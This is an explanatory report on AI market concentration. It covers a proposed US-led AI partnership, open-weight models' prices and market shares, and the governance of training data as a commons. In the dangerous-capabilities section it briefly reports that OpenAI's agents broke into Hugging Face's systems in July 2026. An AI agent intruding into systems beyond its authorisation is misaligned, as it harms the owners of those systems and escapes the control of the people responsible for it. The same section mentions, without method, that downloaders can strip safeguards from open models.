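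Belfield himself proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and private companies. He models it on the programme that developed the F-35 fighter, in which the American company Lockheed Martin leads the work and partner countries share the cost. The partners are in three tiers, depending on how much they contribute. Those in higher tiers get more access to the technology, more chances to bid for contracts and earlier delivery. Belfield acknowledges that the programme is notorious for overspending and delays.

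He compares this partnership with a purely private project and a purely American state project. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and protection against misuse, second for security and last for feasibility. These are his own judgements, and he says the field has no consensus. He expects less misuse mainly because several democratic governments would have to agree on decisions.

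The table sets out who would gain control under each design.

| Design | Who would own the result | Who would benefit first | Likely effect on concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | Member states | Researchers | Spreads knowledge, but may leave company profits alone |
| Airbus for AI | The national bodies in the consortium | Customers in member countries | Adds a large competitor |
| US-led partnership | Governments and companies, as their contracts provide | Partners, in order of contribution | May replace several frontier developers with one |

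The partnership could increase concentration because Belfield wants to bring frontier training together at one cluster and later merge the remaining projects into it. The same paper also proposes denying advanced chips to countries that don't meet agreed safety rules, which would make it harder for an outsider to start a competing project. The companies could profit, since Belfield thinks they wouldn't join willingly otherwise. Several governments might supervise the project, but customers would have fewer independent suppliers, and shareholders could earn monopoly rents from a project that taxpayers had helped build.

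A reasonable reply is that if frontier training runs come to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, the market may support only one or two developers anyway, and a monopoly accountable to several parliaments is better than one accountable to its owners. Belfield makes his case conditional on costs continuing to rise with computing power. If cheaper training methods let more developers compete, the partnership would create the monopoly it was meant to supervise. Public ownership of the model, or a limit on the companies' profits, would address part of the problem but would make companies less eager to join.

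### When an older model is good enough

A model some way behind the frontier is most useful for tasks with a fixed standard. Ticino needs accurate translations, and a translation that was good enough last year is still good enough after a company releases a better model. Much of what schools need is similar, because the curriculum doesn't get harder as models improve. A school may care more about keeping pupils' data private and having the same tool available all year than about using the most capable model.

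Courts have even more reason to value control over the model. A court that runs its own copy can keep files in the building, let outside experts examine the training data and freeze the version it uses, whereas commercial providers may change their models with little notice. The public model may still be inaccurate, so a court would have to test it on the court's own documents and restrict it to tasks, such as translation or searching transcripts, where staff can check the output.

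A small firm can use an older public model to draft letters, sort invoices or answer routine questions. It gains less if its competitors use frontier systems to write software or design products at a fraction of its cost. The firm's position then depends on the gap between the models, and the public model may only slow its decline. The gap also matters when defending a network against attackers who have better AI. Scientists can't study the newest capabilities, or their dangers, on a model without those capabilities.

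Public bodies could shorten the lag by hosting other developers' open-weight models. Schneier and Sanders say that free open and Chinese models trail those of the leading laboratories by only a few months. Running a public chatbot takes relatively few chips, so hosting one of these models is far more realistic for most governments than paying for a frontier training run every year. A school could use the better hosted model for ordinary lessons, and a court that needed to inspect the training data could use Apertus. Public developers would still be worth funding, because they keep the skills to train a model if companies stop publishing theirs.

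Even then, public access would not make every contest fair. A reliable model may be enough for a judge, but a tenant who prepares her case with a free public model could still face a landlord whose lawyers use a much better one.

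## Open-weight models and their effect on prices and market share

Companies gave away trained models well before Switzerland released Apertus, and on a much larger scale. Their open-weight models are the biggest test so far of whether a freely copied AI resource can weaken the dominant companies in the market.

### How free weights push prices down

Anyone with enough chips can host an open-weight model and sell access to it, whereas only the developer of a closed model, or a partner it chooses, can sell access to that model. Competition between hosts should therefore push the price of using an open-weight model towards the cost of the computing needed to run it.

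Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, compared the hosts and prices of open and closed models on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one account. They estimate that it handles just under 1% of the market. Sixteen hosts there offered DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had five sellers, but they all charged the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. In the summer of 2025, customers paid an average of $0.23 per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed ones. Open models with more hosts also tended to be cheaper, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

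Some of that price gap exists because closed models are often better, but a large gap remains between models of similar quality. The open model Qwen 235B cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and scored higher on a set of graduate-level science questions (75% against 67%).

Competition between hosts has since grown. According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*, more than 40 hosts on OpenRouter offer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at an average of about one US cent per million input tokens. DeepSeek itself charges as little as 15 cents, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). Competition explains only part of the difference, because hosts also heavily discount text they have recently processed, and coding tools send the same text many times.

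It is harder to show that open models have forced down the price of closed ones. Nagle and Yue found that prices within each family of models barely changed in the summer of 2025. OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens for GPT-5 that November, and $2 for the newer GPT-6.1 Sol in October 2026. But Dong-A Ilbo reports that American companies have responded to Chinese competition by releasing a series of cheaper models. Customers who don't need the newest model have therefore gained the most.

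### Shares of use and shares of spending

Open models accounted for 21% of tokens and 4% of revenue in Nagle and Yue's data. Later figures for OpenRouter come from two newsletters, whoisnnamdi (*Tokens Aren't Fungible*) and one by the investor Tunguz. Figures for a second gateway, run by the software company Vercel, come from Kitson (2026), *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, and an investment newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*.

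| Period | Gateway | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to September 2025 | OpenRouter | 21% | 4% | Nagle and Yue |
| End of 2025 | Vercel | 7% | Not reported | Banyan Hill |
| April 2026 | OpenRouter | About 30% | Not reported | whoisnnamdi |
| June 2026 | OpenRouter | 69% | Not reported | Tunguz |
| August 2026 | Vercel | 56% | Not reported | Kitson |
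| September 2026 | Vercel | Over 71% | About 23% | Banyan Hill |

Open models' share rose steeply on both gateways. Part of the jump on OpenRouter between April and June may come from different ways of counting, since Tunguz leaves out tokens he could not assign to a named model.

Open models' share of spending is still much smaller than their share of tokens. If they processed 71% of Vercel's tokens for 23% of the money, customers paid about eight times as much per token for closed models. The ratio in Nagle and Yue's data was about six. The price gap has not narrowed, even though open models now handle most of the usage on these gateways.

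From January to November 2026, paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 44-fold and spending grew 7.6-fold, so the average price fell by 83%, according to the company's own figures, reported in UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026). An average can fall even if no seller cuts a price. For example, if customers divide their tokens equally between a model that costs $2 per million and one that costs 20 cents, they pay $1.10 per million on average. If they then use the cheaper model for 90% of their tokens, the average drops to 38 cents, which is 65% lower. The OpenRouter figures don't separate open from closed models, so it is unclear from them how much of the fall came from switching and how much from price cuts.

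Gateways also attract the customers who can switch models most easily, since they only have to edit a line of code. Chinese developers, most of whose popular models are open, supplied about 73% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week around the start of December 2026. By contrast, most people who use a chatbot on their phone have never chosen between hosts. A Lowy Institute analysis, which UA.News also cites, found that American models had 81% of AI app downloads in the third quarter.

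### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the last date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open model, allowing for statistical error, and then averaged the gaps between the two dates. The average was six months if the open model had to have the higher score outright.

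The gap between open and closed models averaged 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, differ by about as much. Nagle and Yue found that open models took an average of 27 weeks to catch up on the science test in early 2024 and 13 weeks in early 2025. But Epoch AI's previous estimate of the lag, from October 2025, was three months, so the gap has not kept narrowing.

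Open models probably lag closed ones by longer than public benchmarks suggest. Epoch AI points out that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. It also notes that closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, standard tests also run models in simple setups rather than in the coding tools developers train them for.

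When open models catch up quickly, a developer has less time to charge for a new capability before a free version appears. Suppose a company spends $1 billion to train a model and an equally good open one arrives six months later. To recover the $1 billion by then, the company has to earn about $170 million a month above its running costs. If the open model arrives after three months, the company has to earn twice as much each month. Faster imitation reduces the rents a leading developer can collect, but it also makes the next training run harder to finance.

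### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It scored 57 on an independent index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. Moonshot published the weights later that month.

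Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, much more than for its previous model. An average task cost about $0.94, roughly the same as with GPT-5.6 Sol and half as much as with Claude Opus 4.8. Moonshot set these prices before it released the weights, when no other host could undercut it. K3 also needs a lot of computing power to run, so competing hosts could not offer it for a few cents. The very low prices for open models are mostly for smaller ones.

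TMTPost's *Kimi K3发布后，最慌的不是英伟达* reports that shares in Zhipu, a Chinese developer of open models, fell 28.49% on the day of the launch in China and another 19.56% the following Monday, a combined loss of about 42%. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, lost 15.62% on the first day. The News International's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 Sparks $30B Valuation Race* (2026) reports that chip makers' shares also fell, while Moonshot's valuation rose past $20 billion. Share prices over a few days mostly reflect traders' guesses, which are fairly often wrong about AI. Still, the release hurt a rival open developer at least as visibly as the closed American ones, and it made Moonshot's owners richer, which shows that a company can give away its model and still concentrate wealth in its shareholders.

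### Why customers still pay

Closed developers' revenue has kept rising. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026. Moonshot's had passed $200 million in April, according to International Business Times' *Chinese Startup Moonshot AI Releases Kimi K3, World's Largest Open-Source Model* (2026). By subtraction, Dong-A Ilbo's figures give Anthropic only about 4% of requests on OpenRouter in early October, so a developer can have a small share of gateway traffic and still have a very large business. In the estimates Nagle and Yue used, OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $10 billion in May 2025 to $12 billion in July. Only about a fifth of it came from selling model access to developers. Most of the rest came from ChatGPT, a finished app for which free weights are a poor substitute.

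Nagle and Yue calculated how much developers would save by switching from closed models to open ones wherever an open model was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. The average price would fall by about 70%, which they extrapolated to savings of $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025. Customers had actually saved far less by using open models, between $350 million and $1.23 billion.

The $24.8 billion probably overstates the waste, because it is calculated as if customers cared only about price and test scores. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this and treat the figure as the value customers place on everything else. Some customers could also have saved money by moving to a newer closed model.

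For demanding work, a small difference in quality can justify a large difference in price. Suppose a programmer's task needs 100,000 output tokens. They would cost $5 at $50 per million, the reported price of Claude Fable 5, and about 7 cents at the 65 cents per million that DonanımHaber gives for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If the programmer costs her employer $100 an hour, the expensive model covers its extra cost if it saves her three minutes. A company that sorts a million short emails a day has no such reason to pay more, so it makes sense that open models process most of the tokens even though closed models earn most of the revenue.

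Switching also takes work. Companies write long instructions to suit one model's behaviour and may have to rewrite and retest them for another. An established supplier also gives them someone to hold responsible when something goes wrong, and managers are unlikely to lose their jobs for buying from OpenAI. Nagle and Yue also met organisations that believed that using an open model would expose their data to competitors, or that foreign agents could read what they typed into a Chinese model even if they ran it on their own machines. Better information could correct those beliefs, but switching would still take work. The study does not establish how much each of these reasons matters.

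Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, argues in *China has all but caught up* that no developer has a lasting technical advantage, so more competitors will enter, prices will fall and profits will be scarce. He thought K3 might ruin OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to go public. The growth in revenue counts against his view that customers have little reason to pay, but not against his prediction about profits, since a company can have enormous sales and spend it all on chips. Cloutier and colleagues think the newest open models can do much of the coding work that produced Anthropic's revenue, which makes them a more direct threat than the models of 2025 were.

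### Who controls the computing

In a 2024 paper, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that open AI does little to disperse power, because a few companies would still control the chips, the data, the most widely used development software and the channels through which AI reaches customers. Openness may even help these companies, since outsiders who improve an open model do free research for its developer, and people who build on it may rent their computing from the same large companies. Tan and colleagues cite the paper for its warning that volunteers who think they are building shared infrastructure may be helping to concentrate power.

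Even if each parameter is compressed to half a byte, K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a host needs at least 18 of them just to store the model, which would cost $540,000 at $30,000 each. Amazon released its first open-weight model in late 2026, and Nvidia announced that it would expand its own range. Both companies can give models away because they sell the computing needed to run them, and an analyst cited by UA.News suggests that open models can bring companies more cloud and hardware business.

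The main reply to critics is that users don't need to own the chips if enough hosts compete to rent them out. A shop that uses DeepSeek through the cheapest of 40 hosts pays a low price, whoever owns the data centre, and can switch if that host raises its price or changes its terms. Developers lose real power as a result, and the critics give this too little weight.

Competition between hosts of open-weight models does not remove any scarcity rent on chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. If so, cheap models may shift income from laboratories to chip makers and cloud companies without making ownership of that income less concentrated.

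Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that open models would fail to spread power if the best closed models kept their lead or if people needed capital to profit from open ones. The best closed models do lead, but only by months. Running a large service does take capital, but a small firm needs much less to use one.

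### A resource that companies can stop supplying

Companies released every heavily used open model in Nagle and Yue's data, so users don't govern open weights as a commons and have no say in whether those companies release another.

Companies that release weights have a weak incentive to keep doing so. Suppose a developer spends $300 million on training and expects to sell a quadrillion tokens. To break even, it has to charge 30 cents per million tokens above the cost of running the model. Another host can use the free weights and charge 30 cents less. The developer then needs some other reason to publish, such as selling chips, attracting staff or investors, or weakening a stronger rival, and any of these reasons can disappear when the developer's strategy changes.

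Some companies have already become less open. Epoch AI's list of models shows that Meta, once the best-known American publisher of weights, offered Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own service. Alibaba likewise kept Qwen 3.6 Plus on its servers, although it had released the weights of many earlier Qwen models. Companies can also resume releasing weights. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that a major American laboratory did so during the summer.

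Licences are another weakness. Tan and colleagues note that the licence for Meta's Llama models is explicitly revocable. If Meta revoked it, Meta couldn't delete the copies users had already downloaded, but a company with cautious lawyers might stop using them. Users also couldn't easily build a replacement without knowing what data the model was trained on. Mozilla examined sixteen prominent open releases and found that none included the full account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

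Open models may also depend on the closed ones they compete with. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) says K3's weaker results in mathematics and cybersecurity could be a sign of distillation, though they don't prove it. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its outputs to build competing models. If closed laboratories enforced such rules better, or released fewer of their best models, open models might fall further behind.

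Governments could also interrupt the supply of open models. The strongest ones in 2025 came mostly from China, so if the Chinese government stopped developers from releasing new models abroad, users elsewhere would be left with ageing copies. Mozilla reports that US officials debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it.

### Dangerous capabilities

Some capabilities may never be released openly because of safety concerns. Developers can monitor a closed model, block some requests and withdraw it if it proves dangerous, but anyone who downloads an open model can keep it and remove its safeguards.

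The dispute is sharpest over cybersecurity. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the best open model it had tested by the summer of 2026 was four to seven months behind the leading closed models in this field, compared with six to ten months in its earlier tests. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the gap at six to seven months. If closed developers restrict a dangerous capability but an open model has it half a year later, the restriction has mainly delayed access to it.

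Clem Delangue, the head of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, argues that defenders need open models. His company used one to help defend its systems when OpenAI's agents broke into them in July 2026. Henry Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, replies in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that this is overstated, because criminals can change their methods within a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue's argument is stronger for models whose abilities are already widespread, since withholding another copy mostly disadvantages defenders, but Papadatos's is stronger for a new capability that defenders have had no time to prepare for.

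Withholding a model's weights for safety reasons would also protect its owner's profits, because no other company could host a cheaper copy. Epoch AI lists safety, commercial advantage and competition as reasons laboratories keep their best models to themselves, and outsiders can rarely tell which reason was decisive. Marcus suggests requiring developers to share weights, designs and training data with accredited scientists. That would let independent researchers check a laboratory's claims about danger, but it would not lower prices for other users.

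## Data and knowledge held in common

Users have no say in whether a company releases another open model, but many of them helped write the text these models learn from. Wikipedia's editors, and the programmers who answer one another's questions on Stack Overflow, have maintained shared collections for years, with rules, moderators and ways of settling disputes. This arrangement is close to a commons in the strict sense. It is much less clear whether such communities can also set terms for AI developers, and the best evidence on how people govern a shared resource comes from fishing grounds and irrigation canals.

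### What Ostrom found

In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin described herdsmen who share a pasture and each keep adding cattle until they ruin it. He thought only private ownership or government control could prevent this "tragedy of the commons". Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, looked for communities that had prevented it without either. She and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies and recorded details of 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Thirty-three of the fishing groups had their own rules about who could fish where and how. Farmers ran 25 of the irrigation systems, and 18 of those performed well, a better record than that of the government-run systems.

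Laboratory experiments helped explain why. Eight people each divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that paid a lower return the more the group used it. The group would have earned the most by putting 36 tokens in total into the shared resource. Game theory predicted that they would put in 64, and without communication they put in even more. When the experimenters let them talk, they put in less and earned more, although nothing forced them to keep any promises they made.

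Ostrom had hoped to find the particular rules that made a commons last. She found 27 kinds of rule about who could join and 112 about who could take what, but none reliably separated the successes from the failures. The commons that lasted shared eight broader features, which she published in 1990 as "design principles". A 2009 review of more than 100 later studies found that about two-thirds supported the principles.

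*Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (Hess and Ostrom, 2007) extended this work to knowledge. Open access ruins Hardin's pasture, but it usually makes knowledge more valuable, because using knowledge doesn't deplete it. A knowledge commons is more likely to suffer from too few contributions, pollution by bad material, or enclosure. New technology can make enclosure easier. Libraries around the world kept their own copies of the printed journals they bought, but a publisher that licenses an electronic journal keeps control of it and can withdraw it.

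Hess and Ostrom doubted whether principles drawn from small, homogeneous groups would work for something as large as knowledge, and left the question to further research. *The Unfolding of the Knowledge Commons* (Hess 2012) still listed the question as a gap in the field.

### The principles applied to training data

The table applies the eight principles to a training-data commons, meaning text, images or recordings that a community produces and AI developers train on.

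| Principle | In a fishery | For training data | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows which boats may fish the bay | Fails | Crawlers, the programs that copy web pages automatically, can hide who sent them |
| Rules that fit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | Those who catch more do more of the upkeep | Fails | Volunteers do the work, and the company that gains most may give nothing |
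| Users help make the rules | Fishers vote on the season | Partly holds | Contributors have a say, but AI developers never joined and don't feel bound |
| Monitoring | Neighbours see each other's catch | Fails | Copying leaves the original in place, and training happens out of sight |
| Graduated sanctions | A warning, then a fine, then exclusion | Mostly fails | A site can slow or block a crawler, but can't retrieve what it took |
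| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A meeting at the harbour | Partly holds | Editors can settle quarrels among themselves, but a dispute with a company may mean a lawsuit |
| Outside authorities respect the community's rules | The state recognises the fishers' limits | Uncertain | Courts are still deciding when training needs permission |
| Layers of governance | Harbour committees within a regional body | Holds | Each language edition of Wikipedia has its own rules within a global organisation |

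The list leaves out another advantage of the fishery, which is that fishers in one harbour tend to have roughly similar means, and a man who cheats this year will need his neighbours next year. Google's parent company takes in more revenue in a day than the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, raises in a year. A fine that Wikipedia's editors would consider enormous might be too small for Google's board to discuss.

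### Why people stop contributing

Training an AI model on an online encyclopedia doesn't use it up, but chatbots can damage it later by drawing away people who would have visited the site. Those people don't see its appeals for donations, correct its mistakes or post questions whose answers would have helped others. Researchers call this the "paradox of re-use".

The most careful estimate comes from del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*. They compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow with posts on four sites that ChatGPT was less able to replace. Two were programming forums for users in Russia and China, where OpenAI doesn't officially offer ChatGPT. The other two were mathematics forums, chosen because early versions of ChatGPT were bad at mathematics. The comparison removes the effects of shocks that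 hit all five sites, such as holidays.

Weekly posts on Stack Overflow were already falling by about 7,000 a year before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They then fell from around 60,000 to 40,000 in six months. Relative to comparison sites, the decline averaged 15% over those six months and reached 25% by the end. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider 25% a lower bound, since ChatGPT probably also drew some people away from the comparison sites.

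The decline has since become much steeper. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, examined more than two million questions about 30 programming languages. By November 2025, question volume was about 80% below the earlier trend. They had no comparison sites, so the figure includes the effects of anything else that hurt Stack Overflow in those three years.

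They also found that easy questions disappeared first. Among questions about Python, the most popular language on the site, basic ones fell from about a third of the total to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. An AI model, which the researchers had checked against human judgements, sorted the questions by difficulty. In the 2024 study, by contrast, posts received about the same votes as before, and experts cut back as much as beginners did. Both results can be right, because six months is a short time and a simple question may earn many votes.

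Advanced questions, not only trivial ones, have probably become rarer. If Python questions fell by the same 80%, only 20 remain for every 100 that the old trend predicted. About 11 of those 20 are advanced, compared with 15 of the predicted 100.

People who answer questions have left too. In the sample from *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026), 4,506 people answered questions only before ChatGPT's release, 2,802 answered both before and after, and 611 started afterwards. Those who stayed each answered about as many questions as before. ChatGPT may not explain every departure, since occasional contributors often leave any website. But newcomers have replaced only a small share of the people who left.

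Programmers benefit from getting answers in seconds, and the public loses little when they take common questions to a chatbot. But when someone uses one to fix a fault in newly released software, the solution may exist only in her chat history and the company's records. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues worry that the leading company could keep learning from such conversations while its rivals have less and less new public text to learn from. That would strengthen the feedback loop that Verdegem describes.

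### Wikipedia's readers and servers

The evidence of harm to Wikipedia is weaker. Pew Research Center reports Wikimedia figures showing that human page views fell by roughly 8% in 2025 compared with the same months of 2024. Wikimedia discovered the decline by accident. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* explains that unusually heavy traffic around May 2025 had looked human, but much of it came from bots designed to avoid detection. A village archive has little chance of monitoring who copies its collection if one of the world's largest websites can't easily distinguish human readers from bots.

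Wikimedia blames AI answers and social media for the fall. Some earlier research gives modest support to the part about AI. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found that articles resembling ChatGPT's answers lost views relative to other articles, but the evidence on edits was inconclusive. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) reports that views of some scientific topics fell slightly, but does not determine the cause.

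A randomised trial gives better evidence that AI answers can take visitors from websites. Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen gave people a browser extension that showed or hid Google's AI summaries at random. When a summary appeared, clicks on ordinary search results fell by 39.8%, while clicks on advertisements stayed the same, according to PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8%*. The trial covered the web in general, so the effect on Wikipedia may be larger or smaller.

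Wikipedia sells no advertising, but its editors and donors come from its readers. The Wikimedia Foundation fears that fewer visits will mean fewer of both, according to a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. So far, the evidence that people are reading Wikipedia less is much stronger than the evidence that they are editing it less. Research reviewed in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) suggests that language models make it easier for new editors to start, but also raise the standard that others expect newcomers to meet.

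Copying also puts a load on Wikipedia's servers. Three Wikimedia staff members, quoted in Pixel Envy's *How Crawlers Impact the Operations of the Wikimedia Projects*, reported in April 2025 that the total bandwidth used to download images and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of automated scraping. Most human readers want the same popular pages, and Wikimedia keeps temporary copies of these around the world. Bots request everything, including obscure pages that only the main data centres hold. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, bots account for 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic.

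Smaller institutions have less server capacity to spare. GLAM-E Lab's *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline* describes how museums and archives began reporting in late 2024 that swarms of bots had strained their servers and sometimes brought them down. An archive that put its photographs online for everyone may then have to choose between paying more for hosting and restricting access.

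### Websites that closed themselves off

Many websites have restricted crawling, either in their terms of service or through a small file called robots.txt that asks crawlers to stay away. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group, audited 14,000 web domains for its 2024 paper *Consent in Crisis*. Between 2023 and 2024, robots.txt requests came to cover at least 5% of all the text in C4, a widely used training dataset, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling of 45% of the dataset.

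Website owners use robots.txt files to ask crawlers not to collect their text, but the files cannot block crawlers. Developers who honor these requests therefore lose text that others still collect. The team behind Apertus, the Swiss public model, chose to honor them.

In their 2025 study *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues trained small models with and without text from sites that had opted out. Leaving it out made almost no difference to general knowledge, but it hurt performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine when major publishers were missing. This is encouraging for public developers who want to respect authors' wishes, but less so for writers of general text, who have little leverage if models perform almost as well without their work.

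### Ways to make large users give something back

The remedies differ most in what happens when a company simply takes the data.

| Remedy | Who decides | Who receives payment | What stops a large firm from taking without giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly licensed collections | Authors choose the licence; the collection's builders choose what to include | Usually nobody | Nothing |
| Data trust | Trustees with a duty to the contributors | The contributors, or projects for their benefit | Trustees can refuse access and sue over a broken contract |
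| Data cooperative | Members, usually by vote | Members | Members can refuse access together |
| Reciprocal licence | Whoever holds the copyright | Usually nobody; users share their own work in return | Copyright law, where training needs permission |
| Creative Commons signals | Whoever holds or looks after the collection | Whoever the signal names, if it asks for money | Mostly reputation |
| Paid access | The organisation that runs the site | That organisation, seldom its contributors | Limits on free access; firms that want a faster feed must pay |
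| Collective bargaining | Representatives of the people who produce the information | Those people, as the agreement provides | The threat of withholding a large body of work at once |

Openly licensed collections are most useful to developers who can't afford lawyers. Common Corpus, which the French company Pleias coordinated, contains about two trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or freely licensed. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and its partners released the Common Pile in 2025 and used it to train a model that roughly matched Meta's Llama 2 of the same size. But Common Corpus has less than a seventh as much text as the Apertus developers used, and OpenAI and Google can freely download both collections too.

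Trusts and cooperatives most closely resemble the harbours Ostrom studied, because they have defined members. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, is formally neither, but it shows how a community can guard its data. In 2018 about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of Māori speech for it in ten days. Te Hiku keeps the recordings under a licence that requires users to benefit Māori people. But the community had no control over Māori audio that others had already put online, and OpenAI used some of it to train its Whisper speech model.

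Wikipedia and Stack Overflow publish under reciprocal licences, which let people use a work if they share what they make from it. AI companies argue that they don't need a licence for training, and in June 2025 two American judges accepted versions of that argument in cases about books. The same month, Creative Commons, the organisation behind these licences, proposed "signals" that a collection's keeper can use to ask AI developers for credit, money, support for the wider commons, or openness in return. Because signals are only requests, they might work on a company that cares about its reputation but not on a bot that hides its identity.

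Vincent and colleagues suggest another kind of licence, which would let everyone except the market leaders use a collection. Meta already does something similar for its own benefit. Its Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission, which affects its largest rivals and very few others. A community could copy the idea, but it would need much better legal help than most communities have.

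Paid access avoids much of the copyright dispute. Through Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation sells large companies a fast, reliable feed of Wikipedia's text, while anyone else can still read and copy the text for free. The companies pay for delivery, which the foundation can withhold, rather than for text it has already given away. The income is still a small part of the foundation's budget. A site that came to depend on such payments might also be reluctant to upset its biggest customers.

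### Bargaining as a group

Vincent and colleagues consider collective bargaining the most promising approach. Journalists, researchers, artists and other producers of information would pool their rights and let trusted representatives negotiate with AI companies over payment, permitted uses and reporting. A person who bargains alone is at a serious disadvantage because her work is usually replaceable. Suppose the archives of 100 local newspapers are worth $50 million to a developer, but any 99 of them are worth $49.9 million. Each archive adds only $100,000, so 100 separate deals bring in at most $10 million. If the papers negotiate together, they can withhold all 100 archives and bargain for a much larger share of the $50 million.

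Competition law may forbid them to do this, since sellers who agree on a price look a lot like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues therefore want a "safe harbour", an official assurance that such groups are legal. They also want better ways to measure how much a dataset improves a model, because neither side can easily tell whether a price is fair. They admit that workers could also form cartels that harm the market.

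Authors have already obtained money as a group, though through a lawsuit. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a class action. The case is an imperfect precedent because the payment was for pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the authors might have received nothing if Anthropic had bought every book second-hand.

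The results on opt-outs suggest that bargaining would work best for groups like medical publishers, whose text developers would miss if it were withheld. Most bloggers and forum users have little leverage unless an enormous number of them act together. It is also hard to say who should represent a million anonymous Wikipedia editors, some of whom would refuse payment on principle.

*Plan for Public Intelligence* (2026), a manifesto from the publisher isolarii, proposes a more radical separation between those who hold data and those who compute with it, so that developers never get copies. A hospital would keep its records and grant a "computational warrant" for one agreed purpose, and cryptography would enforce the limit. This would solve the monitoring problem, which Ostrom's fishers never had. But computing on encrypted data is still far slower than ordinary computing, and the method can't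 protect text that companies copied years ago. It looks more promising for medical records than for the web.

### Who gains from openness, and who gains from restriction

Vincent and colleagues also give a reason not to open everything. Anyone may use public information, but users with more capital can gain more from it. Suppose an open archive makes each dollar spent on training 1% more productive. A company that spends $10 billion gains $100 million, and a university that spends $10 million gains $100,000. Both are better off, but the gap between them has grown by almost $100 million.

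Closing the archive could easily make matters worse. If its owner charges everyone $20 million, the company pays and is still $80 million ahead, while the university goes without. The company may not need to pay if it copied the archive before the owner closed it. A newcomer can get some old pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, but not the private conversations that established developers have collected since. High licence fees and exclusive deals would therefore protect the firms that authors want to restrain.

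A fee that rises with the size of the user avoids the worst effects of both. At 0.5% of training spending, the company in the example would pay $50 million and the university $50,000, and each would keep half its gain. The owner could also exempt small users and refuse exclusive contracts. Of the remedies in the table, paid access and collective agreements are the easiest to design this way. Someone still has to find out how much each developer spends and catch those who don't pay, which a single website can't do. A government could require developers to disclose their spending and data sources, which would probably help more than another voluntary signal.

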